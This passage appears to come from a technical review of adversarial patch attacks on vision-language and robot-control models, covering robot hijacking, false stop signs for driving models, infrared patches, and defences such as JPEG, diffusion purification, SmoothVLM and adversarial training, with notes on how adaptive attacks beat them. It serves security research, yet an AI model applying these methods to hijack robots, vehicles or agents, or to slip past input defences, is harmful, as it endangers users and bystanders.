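| Model controlling the robot | No patch | Patch made from simulator pictures | Patch made from real-robot recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5% | 0.5% | 2.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT, one model for all groups | 98.3% | 5.8% | 40.3% |
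| OpenVLA-OFT, one model per group | 97.0% | 43.5% | 61.5% |
| π0 | 92.0% | 86.0% | 83.5% |

A patch of random noise left OpenVLA's success rate at 71.7%, so covering part of the picture explains little of the effect. The attack also worked well on OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained version of OpenVLA. But the success rate of π0, which has a different design and different training data, fell by only 6 to 8.5 percentage points.

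*When Robots Obey the Patch* labels the last column "physical" because the patches were made from recordings of real scenes, but these tests also took place in the simulator. That mismatch between real training scenes and simulated test scenes is a more likely cause of the weaker results than the explanation the paper gives. It cites the greater clutter and blur of real scenes and says a real robot's mechanics can smooth out some errors, but mechanics cannot explain a difference between two sets of simulator tests.

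The patch was trained at random positions, but the simulator tests used preset positions, chosen so that it did not hide any objects. The results therefore do not show how often the patch works at a random position. The only evidence from a real robot is a demonstration with three tasks and three attempts at each. The robot failed every time, with the patch in different places. The demonstration did not include a comparison with an ordinary picture of the same size, so some failures may have had other causes.

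The attention formula also contributed less than its prominence suggests. With the full patch from real-robot recordings, the OpenVLA-OFT models for single groups completed 61.5% of tasks. They completed 62.5% without the attention term and 63.5% without the movement words. Each figure comes from 400 attempts, so differences this small could easily be due to chance. The success rate rose to 85.8% when the program no longer tried to change the picture's vectors, so this part of the objective accounted for most of the patch's effect.

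### A patch that replaces the robot's arm

Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-Hijack*, aim at something more specific. They argue that a model has to find the robot's arm in the picture before it can plan a movement. If the model takes the patch for the arm, it will plan every movement from the wrong starting point. Their program minimises

L = L_suppress + λ · L_inject

L_suppress measures how similar each grid square's vector stays to its original after the patch is added. It gives up to three times as much weight to the squares that receive the most attention, which tend to show the arm. L_inject pulls the patch's vectors alternately towards words such as "arm" and "claw" and towards the average vector of the real arm. The objective is averaged over pictures and instructions, but not over random positions.

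Fu and colleagues used OpenVLA and recordings of real robots to make a patch covering 5% of the picture. They tested it in LIBERO on four models from each of three families, with 500 attempts per model. They also tested a patch of random noise and an ordinary picture of a robot arm. This table gives failure rates averaged over each family's four models. A higher rate means a stronger attack.

| Model family | No patch | Random noise | Picture of an arm | Optimised patch |
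|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 25.6% | 31.9% | 50.1% | 99.8% |
| UniVLA | 5.1% | 6.9% | 10.3% | 73.5% |
| CronusVLA | 8.3% | 9.6% | 10.0% | 17.8% |

The optimised patches clearly show joints, metal surfaces and grippers, so people can recognise what they imitate. Comparing them with the plain picture gives an estimate of how much of their effect comes from this visible content. With the noise patch as the baseline, the plain picture had about a quarter of the optimised patch's effect on OpenVLA and about a twentieth on UniVLA. Looking like an arm to a person evidently helps, but most of the effect comes from something the plain picture lacks.

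Earlier attacks on robot models were designed only to maximise errors in the robot's movements, yet their patches came to resemble grippers and arm joints, much as Bailey and colleagues' patches came to show words. *When Robots Obey the Patch* treats this as overfitting to one robot's appearance, which should make a patch work less well on other models. Fu and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion, that all these models rely on recognising the arm. Both new patches transferred better than the earlier ones, but nobody has compared them with each other. The plain arm picture caused more failures on average across the twelve models than the earlier patches made from real-robot recordings. This supports Fu and colleagues to some extent, but most of the picture's advantage came from the OpenVLA models.

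### Driving scenes and readable signs

In *PhysPatch*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2025) tried to make general-purpose vision-language models see a stop sign that was not there. A car that brakes for no reason can block traffic or cause a collision. For each of 992 driving scenes, GPT-4o chose a plausible surface for the patch, such as the side of a parked vehicle. They then optimised the patch's shape and colours until it covered about 1% of the picture, keeping the colours within 16/255 of the surface underneath.

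Each patch was therefore made for one place in one scene, but training varied its position in the encoder's input. At every step, the program cropped a random part of the scene that contained the patch and enlarged it to full size, so the patch appeared at a different position and size each time. With ordinary random crops, which can miss the patch, success on GPT-4o fell from 40.3% to 37.5%.

The attack used three public CLIP encoders and no access to the attacked models. When the models were asked which object was most likely to influence the next driving decision, their answers matched the false stop sign in 38% of scenes for LLaVA-1.6-13B, 26% for GPT-4.1 and 15% for Claude Sonnet 4, as judged by another model. When GPT-4o chose a driving action, the attack succeeded in 37% of scenes. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

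Allowing stronger colours helped only slightly beyond a limit of 16/255. On 100 scenes, success on GPT-4o rose from 18% at 4/255 to 36% at 16/255, but only to 41% at 64/255. Making the patch 150 pixels wide instead of 120 raised it to 42%.

An ordinary stop sign could produce the same answer without any optimisation. *CHAI* (2025) uses this fully semantic approach to attack vehicles and robots with readable signs that carry misleading instructions. The attacker searches for effective wording instead of effective pixels. The attack does not depend on how the encoder's grid divides the sign, so the sign's exact position should matter much less as long as the model can read it. Passers-by can read it too, whereas Guo and colleagues designed their patches to blend in with the surface.

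### Patches for infrared cameras

Infrared cameras record heat instead of visible colour and lose much of an object's fine texture. Hu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Physical-World Semantic Vulnerabilities*, therefore used a coarse pattern of curved lines on a five-by-five grid. About 85 numbers describe the whole pattern, with one to switch each cell on or off and one to set the curve of each line. A colour patch 60 pixels square needs 10,800. The pattern is simple because it was designed that way, not because of training at random positions.

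The same pattern has to work on every picture of a person. Its width is a quarter of the person's height, and it moves with the person, staying in roughly the same place on the body. If the person fills half the height of a 384-by-288-pixel picture, the patch covers about 1.2% of it.

Hu and colleagues tested the patch digitally on 300 infrared pictures of people, using four versions of CLIP adapted to infrared images. An attack counted as a success if the model chose any of the 79 labels other than "person". The patch succeeded on 94%, 62%, 48% and 34% of the pictures across the four models. Three earlier infrared patterns, adapted to the same test, succeeded on at most 34% of the pictures on any model.

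In the tests with a real camera, a volunteer wore the pattern as cold pads under a coat. The pattern showed clearly on camera but was hidden from people nearby, so a patch can be conspicuous in the model's input without being noticeable to people. Hu and colleagues report that the patch also worked in these scenes, though capture conditions limited its effect.

### What printing and photographing change

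Distance has a large effect because a patch's area in the picture shrinks with the square of its distance from the camera. Hu and colleagues filmed indoors from 6.2 to 11 metres, and at the far end the patch fills about a third of the area it fills at the near end. A slanted view also distorts the pattern, lighting changes its colours, and printers cannot reproduce every colour a screen can show.

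Guo and colleagues simulated many of these changes when they trained patches for printing. They shifted the view by up to a tenth of the picture's width and height, rotated it by up to 20 degrees, and scaled it to between 0.25 and 1.25 times its size. They also varied brightness and contrast, and penalised fine detail and colours that a printer can't reproduce. A patch trained this way has to tolerate some movement around its chosen place, but far less than a patch that can be placed anywhere.

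They then tried ten real scenes, first with the patches inserted digitally and then with printed patches photographed in place.

| Model | Inserted digitally | Printed and photographed |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 Vision, 90 billion parameters | 5 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| GPT-4o | 5 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 2 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

In total, successes fell from 15 to 8 out of 40, a loss similar to that of Casper and colleagues' printed patches. Ten scenes are too few to measure the loss precisely or to separate the effects of distance, angle and light. An earlier method tested the same way fell from 8 successes to 2.

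A change in brightness shifts neighbouring pixels by similar amounts, so it preserves most of the contrast between them. This helps explain how such faint patches survived simulated brightness changes of up to 0.1, or about 26/255, even though they could differ from their surface by at most 16/255. Blur and distance are probably more damaging because they mix neighbouring pixels together.

### Why these patches can be so small

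Bailey and colleagues' moving patch had to cover 51% of the image to make the model output a chosen sentence. A patch that large would have to be something like the back of a lorry directly in front of the camera. The later patches are much smaller, but none of them had to meet the same combination of requirements.

| Attack | Share of the picture | Colours | Position in the main tests | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
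| Bailey and colleagues | 51% | Free | Random | Exact sentence |
| Aichberger and colleagues | 12–14% | Within 25/255 | Fixed | Exact program |
| *When Robots Obey the Patch* | 5% | Free | Preset for each group of tasks | Any task failure |
| Fu and colleagues | 5% | Free | No random positions in the objective | Any task failure |
| Guo and colleagues | 1% | Within 16/255 | Chosen for each scene | A false stop sign |
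| Hu and colleagues | About 1%, depending on distance | Dark lines | Fixed on the person | Any wrong label |

Aichberger and colleagues also required exact text, and they achieved it with about a quarter of the area and much less freedom in the colours. Their patches never moved, which alone could explain the difference, since Bailey and colleagues' stationary patches were even smaller.

The goals for the robot and infrared patches are easier. A robot also makes many decisions during a task, so a patch that disturbs only some of them may be enough. Making a model report a false stop sign is a more specific goal, but the model can describe the sign in any words. Nobody has yet shown that a freely moving patch covering 5% of a picture can make a model write an exact command. To test this directly, researchers could train such a patch with the longer and more varied methods now available, then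 measure its success at every position instead of a few preset ones.

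## Do noise, compression and purification remove these patches?

A defender can process an image before the model receives it to try to destroy the attack while preserving the picture. When Bailey and colleagues announced their results online in 2023, a reader proposed an extreme form of this defence, compressing every image so heavily that only details people notice remain. Someone else replied that stronger attacks had already broken most defences of this kind, including JPEG compression. The reply prompted an offer to bet about $2,000 that a system combining several compression methods and several models would still be right on more than half of attacked images after another year of attacks. One of the paper's authors guessed that shrinking images or adding noise might stop the faint-noise attacks, but "possibly not the moving patch attacks", which showed high-level features.

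The author made this guess while the team was still running the tests. The bet excluded images that would look obviously corrupted to an ordinary person, which probably rules out a patch covering half the picture. Winning the bet therefore might not have required stopping any moving patches.

### The tests on moving patches

Bailey and colleagues tested the images that make LLaVA write the malware sentence by adding noise to them and, separately, by compressing them. For the noise, they added a random number between 0 and a chosen maximum to every colour value, capping the result at 1. For the compression, they used JPEG at a range of quality settings. The moving patches kept working under high levels of noise and strong compression. Among the faint-noise attacks, those allowed larger changes to the image survived the added noise better.

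These results fit the author's guess, but Bailey and colleagues used only a few prompts because of limited computing power, and they called the study preliminary. The noise was never negative, so it also brightened the picture by a/2 on average. They had not trained any of the images to withstand noise or compression, so an attacker who did could probably do better.

Size may also explain part of the result, since the moving patches that worked were all much larger than any stationary one.

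### How noise compares with the attack

Random numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and a have a standard deviation of a/√12, or 0.058 for a = 0.2. This can be compared with the change an attack makes to each colour value.

| Change made by the attack | Noise relative to that change |
|---|---|
| 4/255 | 3.7 times |
| 8/255 | 1.8 times |
| 32/255 | 0.46 times |
| 0.5, such as dark letters on a mid-tone background | 0.12 times |

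The noise is larger than the faintest attacks but only about a ninth of the contrast in a bold letter. It also averages out over the many pixels in a letter stroke. The average noise over 100 pixels has a standard deviation of only about 0.006, so the letter remains easy to read.

This comparison does not fully explain why noise stops an attack. In the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used, an attack of 8/255 shifts the sum by about 4,722w because every change pushes the same way. Random noise pushes in all directions, so it typically shifts the sum by only 0.058 × √150,528 × w, or about 22w. Noise would therefore hardly weaken even a faint attack on a linear network. Real networks are nonlinear, and noise probably moves the image to a point where a finely tuned pattern no longer works. Training a patch at random positions removes such patterns, so a moving patch could resist noise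 even if it contained no words.

### What JPEG throws away

JPEG compression saves space mainly by discarding fine detail. It separates brightness from colour, usually stores the colour at half the resolution, and cuts the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels. It describes each block as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from flat to a fine checkerboard. It then divides the strength of each pattern by a fixed step and rounds to a whole number, so any strength below half a step becomes zero. The steps are generally larger for finer patterns, and a lower quality setting makes them all larger.

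If random noise raises or lowers every brightness value by 8 levels out of 255, each of the 64 JPEG patterns has a typical strength of 8. With the standard settings at quality 50, the rounding step for the finest pattern is 99, so a strength below about 50 rounds to zero. At quality 10, even the smallest step is 50, so rounding removes almost all of the noise from a flat area.

A JPEG block that is half dark and half 128 levels brighter, like the edge of a bold letter, has a strength of about 464 in its coarsest wave. JPEG rounds that strength to the nearest multiple of 11 at quality 50 and of 55 at quality 10, so the edge survives both.

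However, an attacker can design noise to concentrate on coarse patterns that JPEG keeps. Allowing stronger noise also lets more patterns survive JPEG's rounding. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a test in which CLIP, with a JPEG-based defence, correctly labelled 83.9% of unattacked pictures, 68.5% with noise of up to 2/255 and 33.4% with noise of up to 4/255. The defence hardly helped against still larger noise.

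### Compression in later attacks

Recent tests on vision-language models confirm that JPEG compression weakens many faint-noise attacks but does not reliably stop them. In *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026), the average attack success rate was 29% after JPEG and 42% after bit-depth reduction, which leaves fewer possible values for each colour. Individual results after JPEG ranged from 8% to 74%. *Enhancing Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Large Vision-Language Models via Intermediate Projector* (2025) reports 84% success on InstructBLIP after bit-depth reduction. In *Seeing No Evil* (2026), an attack that succeeded 92% of the time on Qwen-VL had little success after JPEG or blurring, but it remained largely effective after mild random noise was added.

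HardPatch, the method in *Attacking Hard-Label Large Vision-Language Models with Model-Sensitive Adversarial Patch Designs*, lost some of its effect after JPEG compression and after a diffusion-based defence. The similarity between the models' answers and the target was mostly 0.84 to 0.87 without a defence, 0.75 to 0.76 after JPEG, and 0.71 to 0.73 after the diffusion-based defence. The scores without a defence may not be from the same pictures as the others.

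In *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026), a patch made robots fail in 81.0% of simulated trials without a defence, 79.2% after JPEG compression at quality 60 and 80.2% after blurring. The diffusion-based attack in *Hidden in Plain Sight* still succeeded 90% of the time on OpenVLA and 100% on π0-FAST after JPEG compression at quality 10. Without any attack, OpenVLA failed 23% of the time and π0-FAST failed 14%.

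JPEG worked much better against the patch in *DRIFT* (Tae and Lee, 2026). This 32-pixel patch stays in a fixed position in the view of a robot's wrist camera, over the gripper. It made the robot model π0 fail at 99.8% of the tasks it could otherwise complete. JPEG at a quality of about 50 to 60 or lower largely blocked the attack in three of four groups of tasks. When the attacker accounted for the compression, the attack's success rate rose only from 2% to 28.7%.

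So not every patch resists compression. Tae and Lee's patch has a fixed position, so it can rely on fine patterns that work only there, and JPEG removes such patterns first. The attack also has a sharp threshold. It succeeded at most 8% of the time when each colour could move by up to 0.05 from its starting value, and 97% of the time when the limit was 0.1. Compression may only need to weaken the pattern below that threshold. But the three robot studies used different patches and models, so we cannot tell from them whether position explains the difference.

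### Purification with a diffusion model

A diffusion model generates pictures by removing noise step by step. In DiffPure, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, use one to clean an attacked image. They first mix the image x with random noise ε:

x(t\*) = √α · x + √(1 − α) · ε

The setting t\* runs from 0 to 1 and controls the amount of noise. As it rises, α falls from 1 to almost 0. The diffusion model then removes the noise and fills in plausible detail, and the classifier labels the result. If the noise has masked the attack, nothing in the noisy image leads the model to restore it.

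Nie and colleagues prove that attacked and clean images become harder to tell apart as t\* rises. But the added noise also obscures the picture, so t\* must be large enough to hide the attack and small enough to keep the objects recognisable. Such a setting exists for small perturbations. With t\* = 0.15 and a perturbation budget of 4/255, the classifier ResNet-50 correctly classified 40.9% of attacked ImageNet pictures and 67.8% of unattacked ones. The best model trained on attacked images in their comparison scored 37.9% under attack. The best t\* varied between attacks, and Nie and colleagues infer that stronger perturbations need a larger t\*.

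In *DIFFender*, Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023) looked for a setting that would remove patches. The table shows their results alongside the amount of noise that the usual DiffPure schedule would add. Noise is given relative to the full range of a colour value, after scaling the picture back to its original contrast.

| t\* | Standard deviation of the noise | Result with a patch |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.26 | The patch remains |
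| 0.5 | 1.7 | The patch remains |
| 0.7 | 5.9 | The picture loses its overall structure |
| 0.9 | 29 | The picture loses its overall structure |

At t\* = 0.15, the noise is about 16 times as large as a change of 4/255, but only half as large as a contrast of 0.5. At t\* = 0.5, it is much larger than any contrast in the picture, yet big shapes, whether patches, cars or dogs, remain detectable because the noise averages out over their many pixels. Any setting that hides a bold patch will therefore tend to hide objects of similar size and contrast.

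Kang and colleagues showed these outcomes in example pictures rather than as success rates for each setting. At t\* = 0.5 the patch changed, but not into the background it covered. *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024) repeats the conclusion that no amount of noise solves the problem. Both teams instead use the diffusion model to find the patch, then repair that part of the picture.

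Kang and colleagues also measured the accuracy of the classifier Inception v3 after each kind of processing. They used 512 pictures that it labelled correctly with no attack or defence.

| Processing | No attack | Brown and colleagues' patch | LaVAN patch | Realistic sticker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0.0% | 8.2% | 39.8% |
| JPEG | 48.8% | 0.4% | 15.2% | 13.3% |
| Smoothing | 72.7% | 1.2% | 14.8% | 16.4% |
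| DiffPure | 65.2% | 10.5% | 15.2% | 44.9% |

The attacker took the defence into account when training the two optimised patches, so these figures do not show how well DiffPure would work against an unprepared attacker. The sticker attack uses realistic stickers and searches only for the best place to put them, which makes it the closest of the three to an attack through plain visible content. DiffPure helped only slightly against it, while JPEG and smoothing made the results worse, probably because they damaged the rest of the picture more than the sticker, which does not depend on fine texture.

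### When the attacker plans for the defence

Processing that stops an existing attack may fail against a new one designed with the defence in mind. The reply to the compression proposal cited a well-known example, *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), in which Guo, Rana and colleagues tried JPEG, bit-depth reduction, rebuilding the picture from a random selection of its pixels, and replacing small pieces with pieces of clean pictures. They reported that their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by an attacker with partial knowledge of the system. They credited this partly to randomness and partly to the processing having no usable gradient.

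Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a way round both obstacles. Let g be the processing and f the classifier. Rounding in JPEG means that g has no useful gradient, but its output still looks much like its input. The attacker can therefore run the real processing, then calculate the gradient as though g had changed nothing:

∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f evaluated at the processed image g(x)

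The approximate gradient is slightly wrong at each step but good enough over many steps. If the processing is random, the attacker averages over many random draws, as when training a moving patch. Guo and colleagues' strongest defence had kept accuracy above 60%, but the new attack reduced it to 0% and produced the attacker's chosen label every time. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one conference and found that seven depended on hiding the gradient. They broke six of these completely and one partly.

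The same method could make moving patches more resistant to compression. The program would draw a random position, insert the patch, compress the whole picture and calculate the loss on the result. Bailey and colleagues expected later attacks to include defences in training this way.

Faint noise can also survive processing when the attacker prepares for it. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, trained noise of up to 4/255 to get through one public diffusion-based purifier. They then tested it, without adapting it, on other purifiers that used filtering, compression or diffusion, and it fooled the classifier behind them 80.4% of the time on average. The attacker knew that classifier, so the test concerns only whether a secret purifier protects a known model. Still, it suggests that patches have the greatest advantage over faint noise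 when the attacker has not prepared for the defence, as in Bailey and colleagues' tests.

### Blacking out random pixels

One form of random processing has stopped most patch attacks on vision-language models. *Safeguarding Vision-Language Models Against Patched Visual Prompt Injectors* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes SmoothVLM, which makes up to ten copies of a picture and blacks out a different random 5% to 20% of the pixels in each. It runs the model on every copy, takes a majority vote on whether the attack succeeded, and returns an answer that agrees with the vote. The method is related to randomised smoothing, which takes a vote over noisy copies. The test used 300 pictures on which the attack had worked without the defence. With ten copies, the patches' success rate on LLaVA-1.5 fell below 5%.

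The masking is a strong disturbance. Blacking out 20% of the pixels in a mid-grey picture produces a root-mean-square change of 0.22, almost four times the standard deviation of noise with a = 0.2. Bold words would still be readable after this masking, but these patches evidently depended on something more easily disrupted.

Sun and colleagues also tried an attack that averaged over random masks during training, with very little success. They argue that forcing a whole text through random masking is too hard to optimise. However, their training runs took about 50 minutes on one processor, whereas Bailey and colleagues allowed up to 12 hours for a moving patch. Athalye and colleagues consider it meaningless to limit an attacker's computing power artificially. They broke one defence with a stronger attack that its designers had called "computationally impossible", reducing accuracy from 32.8%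 to zero.

Sun and colleagues also give a formula for how often the vote succeeds. If a single masked copy defeats the attack with probability α, the chance that at least half of N copies do so is

Σ C(N, k) · αᵏ · (1 − α)ᴺ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from N/2 to N

If a single copy succeeds 90% of the time (α = 0.9), a vote over ten copies succeeds more than 99.9% of the time. If α is only 0.4, the vote succeeds 37% of the time, slightly less often than a single copy. The guarantee therefore depends on the patch being fragile. Sun and colleagues measured this fragility for their own patches, but other patches may not share it. They did not vary the patch's position during optimisation. A moving patch with large, readable words would be a harder test.

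SmoothVLM also works against at least one attack that isn't described as a patch. *A Cross-Modal Prompt Injection Attack against Large Vision-Language Models with Image-Only Perturbation* (2026) reports that SmoothVLM kept the attack's success rate at or below 1% on five models in one set of photographs. JPEG compression left it at 4% to 8%.

### What heavy compression would cost

Someone in the online discussion suggested compressing each picture to about one kilobyte. For a 224-by-224-pixel picture, that leaves about 10 bits for each 8-by-8 block, little more than enough to store its average colour. If the word "malware" stretched across a patch 160 pixels wide, each letter would be less than three blocks wide and probably illegible. This compression might therefore remove the words from a moving patch, but large coloured shapes would remain.

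*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) describes a similar but less drastic defence. It gives a classifier several copies of a picture at progressively lower resolutions, with random shifts and noise, and combines predictions from different layers of the network. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues attacked it with faint noise of up to 8/255, reducing its accuracy from 62% to 11% on CIFAR-10 and from 48% to 14% on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with more classes. A first version of their attack had accidentally exceeded the noise limit. The reply, *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles* (2025), found that attacks within the limit often also changed what people saw in the picture. Such a defence may force an attacker to make visible changes, but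 someone using a patch can already make them.

Low resolution can also help an attacker. İncidelen and colleagues' models could read softly shaded text only after shrinking the image had removed the sharper text on top. A defender who shrinks a patched picture could likewise remove a distracting texture and leave the attacker's message readable.

How much these defences reduce ordinary performance depends on the task. The example in the online discussion was a chatbot that recommends landscaping products from a photograph of a garden, a task that needs little detail. One author replied that LLaVA already received pictures only about 200 pixels wide, so much of the detail was already gone. In Kang and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression reduced Inception v3's accuracy on unattacked pictures by about half, but reduced that of the newer classifier Swin-S by only 15%. With SmoothVLM, 67% to 95%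 of answers recovered the content of the original picture.

A computer-using agent would lose much more. Shrinking a screenshot from 1,920 pixels wide to 224 reduces letters 16 pixels tall to less than 2, making most of the page unreadable. The agent could use the small version to choose an area to view in full resolution, but it would then see any attacker's picture in that area in full resolution too.

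## Does training or certifying against small perturbations help?

A defender can change the model instead of cleaning up the image. The two main methods studied for faint noise are adversarial training, which trains the model on attacked images, and randomised smoothing, which gives a proof that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer. Neither guarantees protection against a change as large as a patch. Both may still help, but test results so far are mixed.

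### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for parameters θ that make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training makes it small on the worst version of each image within a budget ε:

θ\* = argmin E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L( f(x + δ; θ), y ) ]

Here f is the model, x an image, y its correct label and δ the noise, and E averages over the training images. Researchers call the set of allowed changes the epsilon ball. Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network, so the training program approximates it with projected gradient descent. The program attacks each image for a few steps, then adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss on the altered image. With seven attack steps, each adjustment takes about eight gradient calculations instead of one.

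Adversarial training does not prove that a model is robust, even to perturbations within the training budget, because the attack used in training may miss the worst one. A large budget can also stop the model from learning at all. In *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019) made no progress when they trained directly at 16/255. They had more success with a curriculum that began at 4/255 and doubled the budget at each stage.

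### The radius of randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing adds random noise to many copies of an image, classifies each copy with f and returns the most common label:

g(x) = argmax over c of P( f(x + η) = c ), with η drawn from N(0, σ²I)

The noise η is Gaussian, with standard deviation σ in every colour value. If the winning label has probability p, above one half, then no change with an L2 norm below

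R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function, which gives the number of standard deviations that corresponds to a probability.

The formula comes from the simple case where a flat boundary at distance d from the image separates the winning label from all others. A noisy copy of the image keeps its label unless the noise towards the boundary exceeds d, so it keeps the label with probability p = Φ(d/σ). Solving for d gives the radius. No other boundary shape with the same p lets a smaller change overturn the vote, so the guarantee holds for any classifier.

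With σ = 1 and p = 0.99, the radius is 2.3. A 60 × 60 pixel patch that changes each of its 10,800 colour values by 0.25 moves the image a distance of 0.25 × √10,800, or about 26. At that contrast, the largest square patch inside the radius is 5 pixels wide.

Taking more copies hardly helps. If all of 100,000 noisy copies get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. For a radius of 26, σ would have to be almost 7, on a scale where colours run from 0 to 1. Kang and colleagues' pictures lost their overall structure at a slightly lower noise level.

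### Why there might be some benefit

In the linear model that Goodfellow and colleagues used, training against faint noise could also weaken a patch. Let S be the sum of the absolute weights. Noise that changes each input value by up to ε can shift the output by at most εS, so a model that withstands the noise must keep εS smaller than its evidence for the right label. If a patch can change each value it covers by up to 1, it can shift the output by at most the sum of the absolute weights on those values, which is part of S.

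With equal weights, a 60-pixel patch covers 7.2% of S. Training at 8/255 protects against a shift of 3.1% of S, and training at 2/255 against 0.8%. The patch could therefore cause a shift about twice as large as the first limit and nine times as large as the second. If a model concentrates its weights on the main object, a patch on the object could cause a larger shift, and a patch in the corner a smaller one. This arithmetic is only a rough guide for real networks.

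### Eyeglasses and stop signs

Wu and colleagues attacked a classifier that had to tell ten people apart. The attacker had full access to the defended model and could freely colour a pair of eyeglass frames covering 6.5% of the image. The best adversarially trained model, which was trained against perturbations of up to 8/255, had accuracy under 40% against strong attacks and below 70% even with no attack. With smoothing, accuracy was below 20% against fairly weak attacks and often almost zero against strong ones.

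Both methods did better on 40 small photographs of stop signs with optimised stickers. After 1,000 attack steps, the undefended classifier recognised 25% of the signs, the best adversarially trained one 42.5%, and the smoothed one (σ = 0.25) 62.5%. Each sign counts for 2.5 percentage points, but the gap between smoothing and no defence is 15 signs.

The defences worked much better against the attacks they were designed for. On faces, a classifier trained in stages on noise of up to 16/255 kept 74% accuracy against noise of 8/255, which reduced the undefended classifier to 0%. A classifier smoothed with σ = 1 kept 83% accuracy at an L2 distance of 3, compared with 3% for the undefended classifier. Changing every value under the eyeglasses by 0.25, however, gives an L2 distance of about 25. Wu and colleagues conclude that the defences failed because real attacks differ too much from the noise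 used in training.

### Patches at random positions

The eyeglasses and stickers stayed in place, but Wu and colleagues also used Brown and colleagues' method to train square patches at random positions and angles, each to produce a chosen label. The table shows how often the classifiers still gave the correct label. Adversarial training raised the perturbation limit in stages to 16/255, and smoothing used σ = 0.5.

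| Patch area | Faces, no defence | Faces, adversarial training | Faces, smoothing | Signs, no defence | Signs, adversarial training | Signs, smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 99% | 94% | 98% | 98% | 97% | 95% |
| 5% | 81% | 48% | 81% | 76% | 87% | 83% |
| 10% | 41% | 34% | 59% | 59% | 70% | 68% |
| 20% | 10% | 24% | 27% | 33% | 51% | 49% |
| 25% | 6% | 19% | 15% | 22% | 41% | 33% |

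On road signs, both defences helped at every patch size. On faces, adversarial training made the 5% patch far more damaging, and all eight versions that Wu and colleagues tried did worse against it than no defence. However, the undefended classifier's 81% accuracy may partly reflect a weak patch, because the team used only 27 pictures to design each face patch.

These patches move, but even the largest covers only half the area of the patch that Bailey and colleagues used to force a model to output a chosen sentence. When patches covered 25% of the image, neither defence kept accuracy above 41%. Wu and colleagues propose training on patches instead of faint noise, which worked much better.

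### Patches borrowed from other models

In *ImageNet-Patch*, Pintor, Angioni and colleagues (2022) tested many more classifiers, but with patches made for other models. They trained ten 50-pixel patches, each covering 5% of the picture and made for a different label, on AlexNet, ResNet18 and SqueezeNet together. During training, they varied the patches' position by up to 68 pixels from the centre and their angle by up to 22.5 degrees. They then inserted each patch into 5,000 pictures and tested 127 classifiers. The table shows some of these classifiers.

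| Classifier | Correct, no patch | Correct, with patch | Attacker's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet, used to make the patches | 58.0% | 9.4% | 61.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 69.7% | 46.9% | 9.0% |
| Inception v3 | 69.6% | 41.2% | 10.6% |
| MobileNet | 73.7% | 54.1% | 1.7% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained, version 1 | 62.5% | 49.5% | 0.5% |
| ResNet-50, adversarially trained, version 2 | 64.1% | 48.6% | 0.3% |
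| ResNet-50, adversarially trained, version 3 | 53.5% | 38.5% | 0.3% |
| A classifier trained on far more pictures | 83.8% | 77.4% | 0.8% |

The adversarially trained networks lost between 21% and 28% of their correct answers. GoogLeNet, Inception v3 and MobileNet, which had ordinary training, lost between 27% and 41%. Adversarial training seems to have helped a little, but the classifier in the last row lost only 8% without it. More data does not reliably help either, since another classifier with extra training pictures lost 31%.

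The adversarially trained networks almost never ranked the attacker's label first. It was among their top ten labels for 3% to 5% of pictures, compared with 14% to 48% for the three ordinary networks and 1% by chance. The patches therefore shifted predictions slightly towards the attacker's label, but most of the errors were other wrong labels. Some of those errors probably occurred because the patch covered part of the object, as any patch would.

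Pintor and colleagues note that attacking each classifier directly would measure its robustness more accurately. This can matter a lot, since Mei and colleagues' noise made with ordinary CLIP barely changed the output of a hardened version. The 0.5% therefore applies to an attacker who has no access to the hardened network and has not trained on a similar one.

### A universal patch against hardened CLIP encoders

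Training a whole vision-language model on attacked images is expensive, so researchers usually harden only its vision encoder. TeCoA does this with ImageNet's class names. It trains CLIP to match each attacked picture with the text for its correct class. FARE needs no labels. It trains a new encoder F to give attacked pictures nearly the same vectors as the original encoder F₀ gives the untouched ones:

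minimise E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of ‖F(x + δ) − F₀(x)‖² ]

Because the new vectors stay close to the old ones, LLaVA can use FARE without further training.

In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) tested versions of both encoders trained at 2/255. They used up to 64 public encoders, none hardened in this way, to make single patterns meant to fool CLIP encoders on any picture. They measured success as the share of its normal accuracy that an encoder lost, averaged over eight collections of pictures. The figures for ordinary encoders come from nine that they had not used to make the patterns.

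| Pattern | Ordinary encoders | FARE | TeCoA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise of up to 12/255 | 75.6% | 13.4% | 6.6% |
| Noise with a penalty on its L2 norm | 89.7% | 58.3% | 27.0% |
| Patch | 96.0% | 96.2% | 95.8% |

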